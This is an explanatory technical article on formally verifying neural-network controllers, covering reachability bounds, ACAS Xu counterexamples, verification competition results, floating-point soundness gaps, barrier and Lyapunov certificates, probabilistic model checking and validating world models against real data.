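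If the bounds are too loose to show whether the policy is safe, the verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each separately. Even the crude interval method proves the drone's first step safe after one split. If x starts in [0, 0.5], the next state is at most 0.55. If x starts in [0.5, 1], the command is at most −1, so the next state is at most 1 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.95.

The verifier can also split on whether a neuron is on or off. If it does this in the second step, the policy is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds become exact too.

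A branch-and-bound verifier sets aside each part it has proved safe and splits the parts it cannot decide. It stops when no parts are left or when it finds a counterexample. The number of parts can grow very quickly. A network with 300 unstable neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (more than 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off. Verifiers therefore estimate which split would tighten the bounds most and try that one first, but they may still run out of time.

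### How the horizon matters

Loose bounds get looser over time because each step starts from the set computed in the previous step. After ten steps, the separate intervals put the drone in [−2.95, 1.5], while the true reachable set is about [−0.5, 0.33].

The true reachable set moves left because the policy never steers right, so a steady wind from the right can push the drone 5 cm further left at every step. The specification "never more than half a metre to the left" therefore holds for ten steps but can fail at the eleventh. Guarantees without a time limit require other methods.

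### Proofs about the network alone

Many verifiers never compute the motion of anything. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual problem. Given a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, the verifier must decide whether

for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true

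The oldest benchmark of this kind is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers computed a large table of advice, then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

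The designers listed properties that the networks should have, such as not advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The standard benchmark has ten such properties and 186 combinations of property and network. When researchers first tried to verify these combinations, some took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

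These proofs need no world model, but they don't show that the aircraft will miss each other. Even if the network correctly advises a turn, the aircraft may be too slow to get out of the way, or the advice may change a few seconds later.

### Adding the motion of the aircraft

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions. They used a world model very favourable to the system, in which the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

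They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all the states that count as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and at the same height, into about 1.3 million small sets.
2. For each set, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the advice would have led to the collision.
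4. They repeated this until either no earlier states remained or the path led back to two aircraft more than 18.5 km apart, where every encounter begins.

They rounded each state to a grid before running the networks, to keep the number of possible network inputs finite. Whenever they found a path to a collision, they replayed it through the original networks without rounding.

They usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it couldn't get away in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A third may have come from the way the networks represent directions. A few seconds before the near collision, the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction but at opposite ends of the network's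 input range, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

Random testing found such cases much less often. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the two aircraft start at different heights and converge, and found about one near collision per 20 million simulations. In all of these near collisions, the system's own aircraft was flying at 376 km/h or less, whereas the backward search found one at 1,058 km/h.

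Bak and Tran did prove the version with rounding safe in the model under narrower conditions, with the system's own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, which is faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof would be of little use to most drones. Bak and Tran also note that safety with rounding does not imply safety without it.

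Another gap in the model is that it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran point out that standard methods can extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

The counterexamples are more informative than the proof. They show that the system can fail even with perfect sensors and pilots who obey it, so better sensors would not remove the fault. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would not have shown whether the system is safe when the other aircraft turns.

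### Whole systems in 2026

CLIPPER is the current state of the art for verifying a policy and its surroundings together. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports tests of it on twelve standard problems. CLIPPER treats the network and the equations of motion, repeated for every step, as one long calculation, and applies bound propagation and branch-and-bound to all of it. It therefore keeps the link between state and command, as in the drone example, and can carry it across several steps.

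Eight of the twelve specifications are true, and CLIPPER proved six of them. For the other four problems, it computed the reachable sets. No other program in the comparison solved a problem that CLIPPER could not. The table shows some of the true specifications.

| Problem | Variables in the state | Neurons | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
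| Controlling the rotation of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Driving a simplified car to a goal | 4 | 500 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Steering a robot past an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| The same, with a network trained for robustness | 4 | 128 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 512 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Stabilising a quadrotor's height | 12 | 192 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

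These times are from a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. Two older programs that use exact optimisation took 66 minutes and four and a half hours on the simplified car. Training also seems to affect the time, since in the two robot problems CLIPPER took about an eighth as long on the robustly trained network.

Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the model of the surroundings, not the network. In the first pass over the simplified car, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable. But the car's position changes at a rate equal to its speed times the cosine or sine of its heading, and the verifier must enclose these curved functions between flat surfaces. Across all the problems, CLIPPER always split the state and never a neuron. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the networks, so it may not hold for larger ones. For systems of this size, simplifying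 the model of the physics would probably do more to make proofs easier than shrinking the network would.

Turning also causes difficulty, because the set of a vehicle's possible positions turns with the vehicle, but CLIPPER encloses each set in an upright box. A square rotated by 45° needs an upright box of twice its area, and the next step starts from that larger box. CORA, the fastest other program on the car and robot problems, can use tilted shapes, which probably explains its advantage there.

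The problems are also much more predictable than real environments. The only disturbance Akinwande and colleagues list is one of at most 0.0001 in the simplified car's speed equation. In the braking-car problem, the car in front always brakes the same way, so the half-second proof covers only that way of braking, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety's driving rules allow for any braking up to a limit.

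The starting sets can be small as well. The simplified car starts within a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading known to 0.01 radians. If the verifier needed equally small sets everywhere, covering an area of 10 by 10 units would take 40,000 proofs, or about 37 days at 79 seconds each. Covering every heading too would take about 63 years for a single narrow range of speeds.

Finally, the proofs apply to a discrete-time approximation of the original problems, which describe continuous motion. The researchers replaced that motion with the rule "next state = current state + rate of change × length of step". For a car braking at 6 m/s² with steps of 0.1 s, this rule overstates the distance travelled by 3 cm per step, or about 1 m over a stop from 20 m/s. Overstating the distance is safe here, but the rule would understate it if the car were accelerating. A proof about continuous motion also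 has to bound this error.

### Larger networks and cameras

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check the network alone, without a model of its environment. At VNN-COMP 2026 the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. One network had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it.

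Those 18 properties are narrow. Each is about one photograph and requires the network to classify it the same way after small changes to certain pixels, in some cases a single pixel. Another benchmark covers camera movements, and the best programs proved 93 of its 100 properties. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a camera on a car at 20 m/s travels in half a millionth of a second.

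The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The type of network and the range of inputs often matter more. One benchmark uses vision transformers, which are image networks with a more complicated structure. These networks have only about 70,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of 200 properties. It solved 38 of 60 problems in a set that the proposer had chosen partly for difficulty.

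When a network takes camera images as input, even stating the property to be proved is harder. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers with a clear physical meaning, while the network with 138 million parameters receives 150,528 pixel values. Nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise, so a property that covered all of them would be pointless. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will receive in use, but that in most cases nobody can define these mathematically. The usual substitute is a small region around each example in the training data. A proof for these regions does not cover images outside them, such as one of a pedestrian in a coat unlike any in the training data.

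To verify what happens after the camera takes a picture, the verifier needs a second network to stand in for the camera, as in the braking systems described earlier. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on a braking system that uses a GAN for this, with four random inputs between −0.01 and 0.01. Every step of the proof must pass through both networks, and each second of driving takes twenty steps.

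Cai, Fan and Bak had worked on the same system in 2025. They joined up to three steps (0.15 seconds) into one large network, then rounded the result outwards to a grid before continuing. This left 3,868 of the 10,000 combinations of distance and speed neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 open. Some of the 1,116 required no analysis of the network, because drag would slow the car enough even if the policy never braked.

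The car's motion is simple, with two variables and linear equations, so the networks are the main obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cases to need splits on neurons, which the smaller problems never needed. A smaller image network would reduce the computation, but its images might be less like those from a real camera.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, NeuralSAT, one of the leading programs, gave 94 answers in 2026 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a benchmark that includes deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and gave none.

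The competition can detect a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a program called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the people who proposed the benchmark had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. A program that answered "proved" every time could have received a perfect score. A better safeguard, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

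### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Even a correct verifier may prove a property of a slightly different network from the one that runs, because verifiers usually reason about real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. This rounding can make the result depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

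Somebody could exploit this to build a drone policy that passes verification and does nothing. Its first layer adds 100 million to x, and its second layer subtracts 100 million. In exact arithmetic this has no effect, so the policy is still u = −ReLU(2x) and the verifier proves that the drone stays within 0.85 m. On the drone's 32-bit processor, the result is 0 for every x between 0 and 1, so the policy never steers and the wind can push the drone to 1.05 m.

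*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrated similar attacks, showing how to construct images that invalidate a verifier's guarantee and, where the attacker can alter the network, how to make a verifier give wrong results. Some verifiers now round their calculations outwards so that their bounds always contain the exact answer.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds on a network's exact output aren't enough, because the deployed network doesn't compute that output exactly. They built networks that detect the precision or order of operations on the computer running them and change their behavior in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. They argue that bounds covering every way a computer might round and order the operations would take far more computation.

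Rounding is probably a minor problem for a network that nobody has tampered with. Its effect is normally tiny compared with the 15 cm margin between the drone's proved limit and the specification, and an engineer can require a similar margin in every proof. A margin gives little protection against a supplier who wants to deceive the verifier, because the supplier can make the effect of rounding as large as the attack requires.

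Rounding also makes it hard to tell which answers are correct. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, the organisers have run each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that proposed the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a program that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of the computer.

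The problem mostly disappears if the verifier runs the network instead of reasoning about it. Bak and Tran did this by rounding the aircraft's state to a grid and running the networks on each grid point they needed. The method works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has only a few inputs. The aircraft would have to apply the same rounding in flight and compute the networks exactly as the verifier did. Engineers could ensure this by storing the verified advice in a table, but the neural networks were meant to save the space a large table takes up.

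## Proving safety without a time limit, and bounding probabilities

A certificate can prove safety without a time limit, unlike a reachable-set calculation, which covers only a fixed horizon. A certificate is a function of the system's state. A verifier can check the function's properties one step at a time, and those properties imply that the system stays safe for as long as the model holds.

### Barrier functions

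Suppose the drone with the one-neuron policy is at most 1 m to the right of its path (x ≤ 1), and the wind w never blows to the right at more than 2 m/s. If x is positive, the next position is 0.8x + 0.1w, which is at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If x is zero or negative, the policy does nothing and the next position is x + 0.1w, which is at most 0.2. Either way x is still at most 1, so the same argument applies to every later step. Checking a single step therefore proves that the drone never gets more than 1 m to the right of its path.

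The function B(x) = x − 1 is a barrier function for this system. A barrier function must meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative in every starting state.
2. B is positive in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or negative in one state, it is zero or negative in every state that can come next, whatever disturbance the model allows.

Conditions 1 and 3 together mean that B never becomes positive, so by condition 2 the system never enters an unsafe state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) gives a more general version, in which B may have to stay low for several steps in a row before the next step is sure to be safe. It also cites a theorem that every safe system has such a function. The theorem is of limited use because a function that equals −1 in every reachable state and 1 everywhere else would qualify, and writing that function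 down requires already knowing the reachable states.

The calculation also gives the strongest wind for which the proof holds. The drone stays within a limit of r metres forever if 0.8r + 0.1w ≤ r, that is, if the wind speed w never exceeds 2r m/s. In a steady wind of 3 m/s, the drone would drift out to 1.5 m.

Here the specification itself supplies the barrier, but often it can't. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 1 m to go satisfies "the gap is above zero", though not for long. A barrier function for the braking car has to include the speed. With d for the gap and v for the speed, this one works once the brakes are on:

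B(d, v) = v²/12 − d

B is positive whenever the car reaches the obstacle while still moving, and zero when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 33⅓ m from the obstacle. If the car decelerates at a, B changes at the rate v(1 − a/6), so it never rises as long as a is at least 6 m/s². On the wet road a is only 4 m/s², so B rises at the rate v/3 and the proof fails.

Time runs continuously in this example, so there is no "next state". For such systems, *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires B to be falling wherever it equals zero. Being level there is not enough, because B could still become positive afterwards. For example, if x grows at a constant rate, x³ is level as it passes zero and then becomes positive. The car's barrier function is sound because it never rises.

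### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function doesn't show that the system reaches its goal. The drone's policy never steers right, so a drone to the left of its path stays there even in still air. Suppose an engineer adds a second neuron, so that u = −2x on both sides of the path. The next position is then always 0.8x + 0.1w. In still air the distance from the path shrinks by 20% at every step, so a drone that starts 1 m away is about 11 cm away after ten steps.

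The distance V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function for this system. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard conditions for such a function: V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path until the system reaches the target. If these conditions hold throughout a region that the system cannot leave, every run that starts in the region approaches the target.

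A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety. Because V never rises during a run, a run that starts with V at or below some value c stays at or below c. If V exceeds c in every unsafe state, such a run never reaches one, and V − c is a barrier function.

With wind, the drone cannot settle exactly on its path. If the wind stays below 0.5 m/s in both directions, the new distance is at most 0.8V + 0.05, so the drone's distance from the path falls towards 25 cm or less. Control engineers call this input-to-state stability, which means roughly that a small disturbance can cause only a small lasting error.

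### Training a network to be the certificate

Guessing a certificate is easy with one variable and very hard with six. Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as the certificate, often together with the policy, in a loop:

1. The training program adjusts the certificate until it meets the conditions at many sampled states.
2. A verifier, or a faster search program, looks for a state in the region where a condition fails.
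3. If it finds one, that state joins the training data and training resumes.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

The proof depends only on the last check, so nobody has to trust the training. In one experiment, Li and colleagues left out the counterexample loop when training a controller for a cart that balances a pole. Every run they sampled ended at the target, yet the certificate never passed verification, and a search found states that violated its conditions. V may rise briefly in a run that still ends well, so a violation does not mean that the pole falls, but it does mean that there is no proof. Using the loop alone also failed, because it needs a controller that already nearly works. With both stages, verification succeeded every time.

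Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the verification into the training. At each update, their program bounds the certificate over whole sets of states instead of evaluating it at single points. The training loss measures how far those bounds are from meeting the conditions, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold. The program must also find where B equals zero, which changes with every update, so it repeatedly splits the state space and discards pieces where B cannot be zero. Verifying during training removes the need for a separate check, but people have to trust the training code that computes the bounds.

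### How large the certified systems are

The results of Li and colleagues give a fair idea of how the difficulty grows with the number of variables.

| System | State variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three other simple systems | 2 | Proof that runs end near the target | 3 to 4 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | Proof that runs end near the target | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that it never leaves one region | 58 hours |
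| Full quadrotor | 12 | No proof, but over a million sampled runs reached the target | None |

For the full quadrotor, a longer search could often still find states that violated the conditions.

The certified region for the cart is more than 300 times as large as the best earlier one, but it fills less than 1% of the box of states used in training. That percentage looks worse than it is, because even a box 30% as wide as the training box in each of four dimensions would fill only 0.8% of it. The certificate still proves nothing about a cart that starts outside the certified region.

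The 2026 verification competition included two sets of certificate problems, for which Ladner and colleagues report figures that look much better. One set concerns a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor with six variables. Two programs settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12, with a time limit of about half a minute per problem. No other program proved any. The two programs were fast partly because a small ReLU network, trained to imitate the quadrotor, replaces the equations of motion, which removes the sines and cosines from the problem. The theorem is therefore about this network rather than the quadrotor itself.

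The other set contains barrier-type certificates for control tasks with two to six variables. The verifier must check the conditions at every state in a bounded space. Three programs settled all 12 problems, and half of the certificates were invalid. The set includes a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each task, so the invalid ones are probably the pre-trained ones.

Alavi and colleagues certified far larger systems: a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method requires the system to be monotone, meaning that a larger state or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. The one-neuron drone is monotone, so the worst case is always the largest x combined with the largest w, and checking x = 1 and w = 2 covers every smaller value. The method also requires that any state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe too, as with the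 number of cars on a congested road.

The program needs no equations, only a simulator that it can run from any state. The proof therefore assumes that the system is monotone, which the engineer must know from some other source. A learned policy can easily destroy monotonicity. If the drone steered six times as hard, it would overshoot, and starting further to the right would leave it further to the left. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, although the resulting bounds may be loose.

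### Combining certificates

Most large systems have no such structure. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that methods for deriving certificates from data mostly suit single systems with few variables and don't apply directly to large networks of connected systems. An engineer can instead certify each part separately and combine the results. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which ARIA funded, gives general rules for doing this.

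Each part of the system has an assume-guarantee contract and a condition on its state. The engineer proves that the condition implies the guarantee, and that if the condition and the assumption hold now, the condition will hold at the next step. To connect the parts, the engineer must also prove that their guarantees, together with an assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption.

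Suppose two drones with the two-neuron policy fly side by side and disturb each other's air. The wind on each is at most 0.5 m/s plus c times the other drone's distance from its own path. Each drone has a certificate guaranteeing that it stays within 1 m of its path, assuming the wind is at most 2 m/s. If c is 1.5, the wind on each is at most 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 m/s when the other is within 1 m of its path, so each certificate's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. The argument is an ordinary induction that uses the positions at one step only to bound the positions at the next, so it isn't circular even though each drone's safety depends on the other's. Ten drones would take ten proofs with one variable each, plus a check that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions, instead of one proof with ten variables.

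Combining Lyapunov functions requires an extra check. If D is the sum of the two drones' distances, its next value is at most (0.8 + 0.1c)D + 0.1. For c below 2, D settles down. At c = 3, it can grow by more than 10% a step, even though each drone is stable on its own. Capucci and Myers track how much decrease each connection uses up, which they call slack, and require that enough is left at the end. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they leave software and the extension to certificates for random systems to future work.

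### Supermartingales

If the wind is random and has no upper limit, a certificate cannot rule out failure, but it can bound the probability of failure. The function V must now be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value after a step must never exceed its current value. A quantity that meets this last condition is called a supermartingale. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start.

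To see why, suppose each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe. The expected value of V still cannot exceed its starting value. If a fraction p of runs become unsafe, V is at least 1 when each of them stops, so they alone contribute at least p to the expected value. Therefore p is at most the starting value of V.

Suppose a robot near a ledge moves one square away from it with probability 2/3 and one square towards it with probability 1/3. Let V be (1/2)ⁿ when the robot is n squares from the ledge. The expected value of V after a step is 2/3 × V/2 + 1/3 × 2V = V, so the condition holds. A robot that starts ten squares away has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever falling, however long it runs.

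The drone cannot have a guarantee without a time limit if gusts of every strength are possible, because one will eventually blow it off course. A weaker condition allows V to rise by up to c per step on average. The probability of failure within N steps is then at most the initial value of V plus cN, so the guarantee again covers only a limited number of steps.

For the two-neuron policy, suppose the gusts are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1 m/s. With V = x², the expected next value is 0.64x² + 0.01, so c is 0.01. A drone that starts on its path has at most a 10% chance of straying 1 m from it within ten steps. If the gusts are also normally distributed, using V = x⁴ lowers the bound to just under 1%. Under that assumption, the true probability is below one in ten million. The 10% bound uses only the mean and standard deviation of the gusts, while the tighter bound also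 depends on how common strong gusts are.

Researchers also train neural certificates for systems with random disturbances, as in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025). These certificates are harder to verify because the verifier must bound an average over all disturbances at every state.

### Probabilistic model checking

If the model has finitely many states, a program can calculate the probability of failure directly, without a certificate. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Once the policy P fixes the action in every state, the next state depends only on the current state and chance. For a neural policy, the program runs the network once in each state and records the action, as Bak and Tran did on their grid of aircraft states.

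Let p_k(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s. It is always 1 in a failed state, and p₀ is 0 in all others. The program then works backwards from the end:

p_{k+1}(s) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, P(s)) × p_k(s′), summed over all next states s′

A warehouse robot's aisle is either clear or blocked. A clear aisle becomes blocked with probability 0.01 at each step. When the aisle is blocked, the robot collides with probability 0.1, and otherwise the aisle is clear at the next step. Starting from a clear aisle, the probability of a collision is 0 within one step, 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 within two, about 0.002 within three and 0.094 within 100. With no time limit, the program instead solves a set of linear equations, which gives a probability of 1 because the robot never stops working.

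The calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If blocked aisles tend to cluster, for example during deliveries, the model needs an additional variable for deliveries.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Measurements usually give a range for a probability instead of an exact value. If the chance of failure per step lies between 0.001 and 0.003, the chance of failure within 100 steps lies between 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% and 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ = 26%. These bounds hold even if the chance per step varies, provided it stays within the range regardless of what happened in earlier steps.

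An average within the range is not enough for this. Suppose the chance of failure at each step is 0.01 on one day in ten and 0.001 on the others. The average is 0.0019, but on the days when it is 0.01, the chance of failure within 100 steps is 63%.

In an interval Markov decision process, the verifier finds the worst combination of probabilities that such ranges allow. Suppose the robot goes next to aisle A with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and to aisle B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The chance of a later collision is 1% from A and 10% from B. The verifier first gives each aisle its minimum probability, which uses up 0.8, and then gives the remaining 0.2 to B, the more dangerous aisle. The worst case is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, and the best is 2.8%. The verifier repeats this for every state at every step, which takes only a little longer than using exact probabilities.

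The worst combination of probabilities may be impossible in reality. Suppose a forklift is always in one of two aisles, in the left one with probability q and otherwise in the right one, where q lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot crosses the left aisle and, much later, the right one. Its chance of meeting the forklift at least once is 1 − (1 − q)q, which is between 75% and 76%. An interval model treats the two crossings separately and allows a probability of 0.6 at both, which gives 84%. Robust Markov decision processes, which are more general, can describe such links between probabilities, but the calculation is usually much harder.

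### Cutting a continuous world into cells

To apply these methods to a drone or a car, the engineer must divide continuous quantities into cells and treat each cell as one state. The number of cells quickly becomes the main obstacle. If each variable is divided into 100 ranges, four variables give 100 million states, six give a trillion, and the full quadrotor's twelve give 10²⁴. A simple program needs about 12 bytes to store a transition. With ten transitions per state, the four-variable model takes up 12 GB, which an ordinary computer can hold, but the six-variable model takes up 120 TB. Model checkers such as PRISM can handle many more states by compressing models with a regular structure, but a learned policy often makes the structure irregular.

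Cells lose information, as the robot's paired bays do. Suppose one cell for the two-neuron drone in still air contains every x from 0.5 to 1 m. A drone at 0.6 m moves to 0.48 m and leaves the cell, while one at 1 m moves to 0.8 m and stays. The verifier must therefore allow any probability of staying from 0 to 1, so it cannot prove that the drone ever leaves, although the real system leaves within four steps.

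An engineer could avoid the wide range by using the midpoint to represent the whole cell, but the result would no longer be a proof. Here it would also be wrong, because the midpoint, 0.75 m, moves to 0.6 m, which is in the same cell, so in this model the drone never leaves that cell.

Smaller cells reduce the problem. With cells 10 cm wide, the verifier can prove that the drone gets within 40 cm of its path. It cannot prove that the drone gets any closer, because from the next cell inwards the drone may again stay in the same cell for a step. But in a system with four variables, making every cell a fifth as wide in each dimension multiplies the number of states by 625.

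## Testing the world model against reality

The proof that the drone stays within a metre of its path assumes that the wind never blows to the right at more than 2 m/s. Checking this assumption requires flying the drone, taking measurements and comparing them with what the model allows. Engineers call this validation, and it can provide evidence for or against the model but cannot prove the model correct.

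### Why a good fit proves nothing

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) gives the classic argument against calling a model "verified" once its output matches measurements, as modellers often did. The paper calls this a logical fallacy, because an incorrect model may match the measurements too. It discusses models of groundwater and rock, such as those used to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

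For example, two errors can cancel out. Suppose the braking car responds after 0.25 s, which is better than the model's limit of 0.5 s, but decelerates at only 5.22 m/s² instead of 6. From 20 m/s it stops in 43.3 m, the same as the model's worst case. From 30 m/s the model's worst case is 90 m, but the car needs 93.7 m. An engineer who measured only the stopping distance from 20 m/s would find nothing wrong.

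A mathematical proof works because its premises contain everything that matters to the conclusion. Oreskes and colleagues call such a system closed and argue that no model of nature is closed, because its inputs are incompletely known and factors it omits can affect the outcome. A model's good record doesn't guarantee that its future predictions will be accurate either. They cite a review of five models whose predictions researchers had compared with later events. None had been accurate, usually because the model's structure was wrong or because conditions had changed. Several modellers had used data from too short a period.

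Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential and others called it impossible, partly because they meant different things by the word. Engineers who build simulations usually ask only whether a model is adequate for a stated use. The planners at Yucca Mountain took this view, and their intended use was compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They had more sympathy for a group of hydrologists who said they did not want certainty and would settle for "engineering confidence".

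The engineers' reply suits formal verification well, because the specification and the proof show what the model is for. The braking model needs only a lower limit on deceleration that the real car never falls below, not a description of the rubber in the tyres. That limit is a claim about every future journey, so no number of good brake tests can prove it, though a single bad one can refute it.

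### From recorded flights to an error bound

For the drone, validation could go as follows.

1. **Choose the quantities that matter.** The specification concerns the distance x from the path. The proof relies on a limit on w, the sideways push that the policy does not command.
2. **Record real flights.** The drone logs its position and its command u ten times a second, with the policy in control.
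3. **Calculate the error at each step.** In the model, the next position is x + 0.1(u + w), so w = (next position − x)/0.1 − u. If the drone moves from 0.50 m to 0.55 m while the command is −1 m/s, w is 1.5 m/s. This figure includes everything the model leaves out, such as motors that respond late.
4. **Fit a bound.** If w never exceeds 1.5 m/s in the data, the limit of 2 m/s leaves some margin. Part of the margin has to cover the sensor. If each position reading can be wrong by 1 cm, the calculated w can be wrong by 0.2 m/s.
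5. **Check the bound on data held back from the fitting.**
6. **Search for mismatches** in conditions likely to cause them, such as gusts between buildings or a nearly empty battery.

An hour of flight gives 36,000 values of w, but they all come from one afternoon's weather. If the engineer holds back every tenth reading, the held-back data will look almost the same as the rest, so the bound will pass easily. Holding back whole days is a better test.

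Held-back data also become less useful as a test with repeated use. Oreskes and colleagues observed that modellers nearly always had to adjust their models again after comparing them with the second part of the data, so the test became part of the fitting. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing. If the modeller revises it 20 times and each version has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is 88%. The modeller needs new data to test each revision.

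The search in step 6 can reveal a problem that would take years of ordinary flights to appear. Curcio and colleagues pointed a powerful fan at a real quadrotor. One controller they tested had a mathematical certificate, which they had derived from a simplified linear model without wind. That controller failed in front of the fan, while their own neural controllers completed the course. Such a test is good for refuting an assumption, but it doesn't show how often the assumption fails in normal use, because the researchers chose difficult conditions.

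### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

This is the "rule of three". The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The bound is a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would produce zero events less than 5% of the time.

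After ten trials without a failure, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. After 3,000, it is one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure, which would take 5.7 years at one brake test a minute, day and night. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the engineer would then need 4.7 million trials.

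The required number of test runs is much easier to reach in a simulator. Curcio and colleagues tested their policies until they had 99% confidence that at most 1% of simulated runs would violate the specification, which takes 459 runs without a violation using the simplest method. But this bound applies only to the simulator they tested in. Two quadrotor policies from the first stage of training passed this check for a small region of starting states. Neither completed a course in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The course may have taken them outside the region they were verified for, as real flights also can.

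The rule of three also assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. If one day in twenty is wet, there is a 36% chance that twenty randomly chosen test days are all dry. An engineer who then runs 150,000 brake tests on each of those days will have three million trials without a failure but no evidence about braking in the rain. The assumption also fails when tyres wear out or other drivers change their habits. Strictly speaking, a software update that changes the policy resets the trial count to zero.

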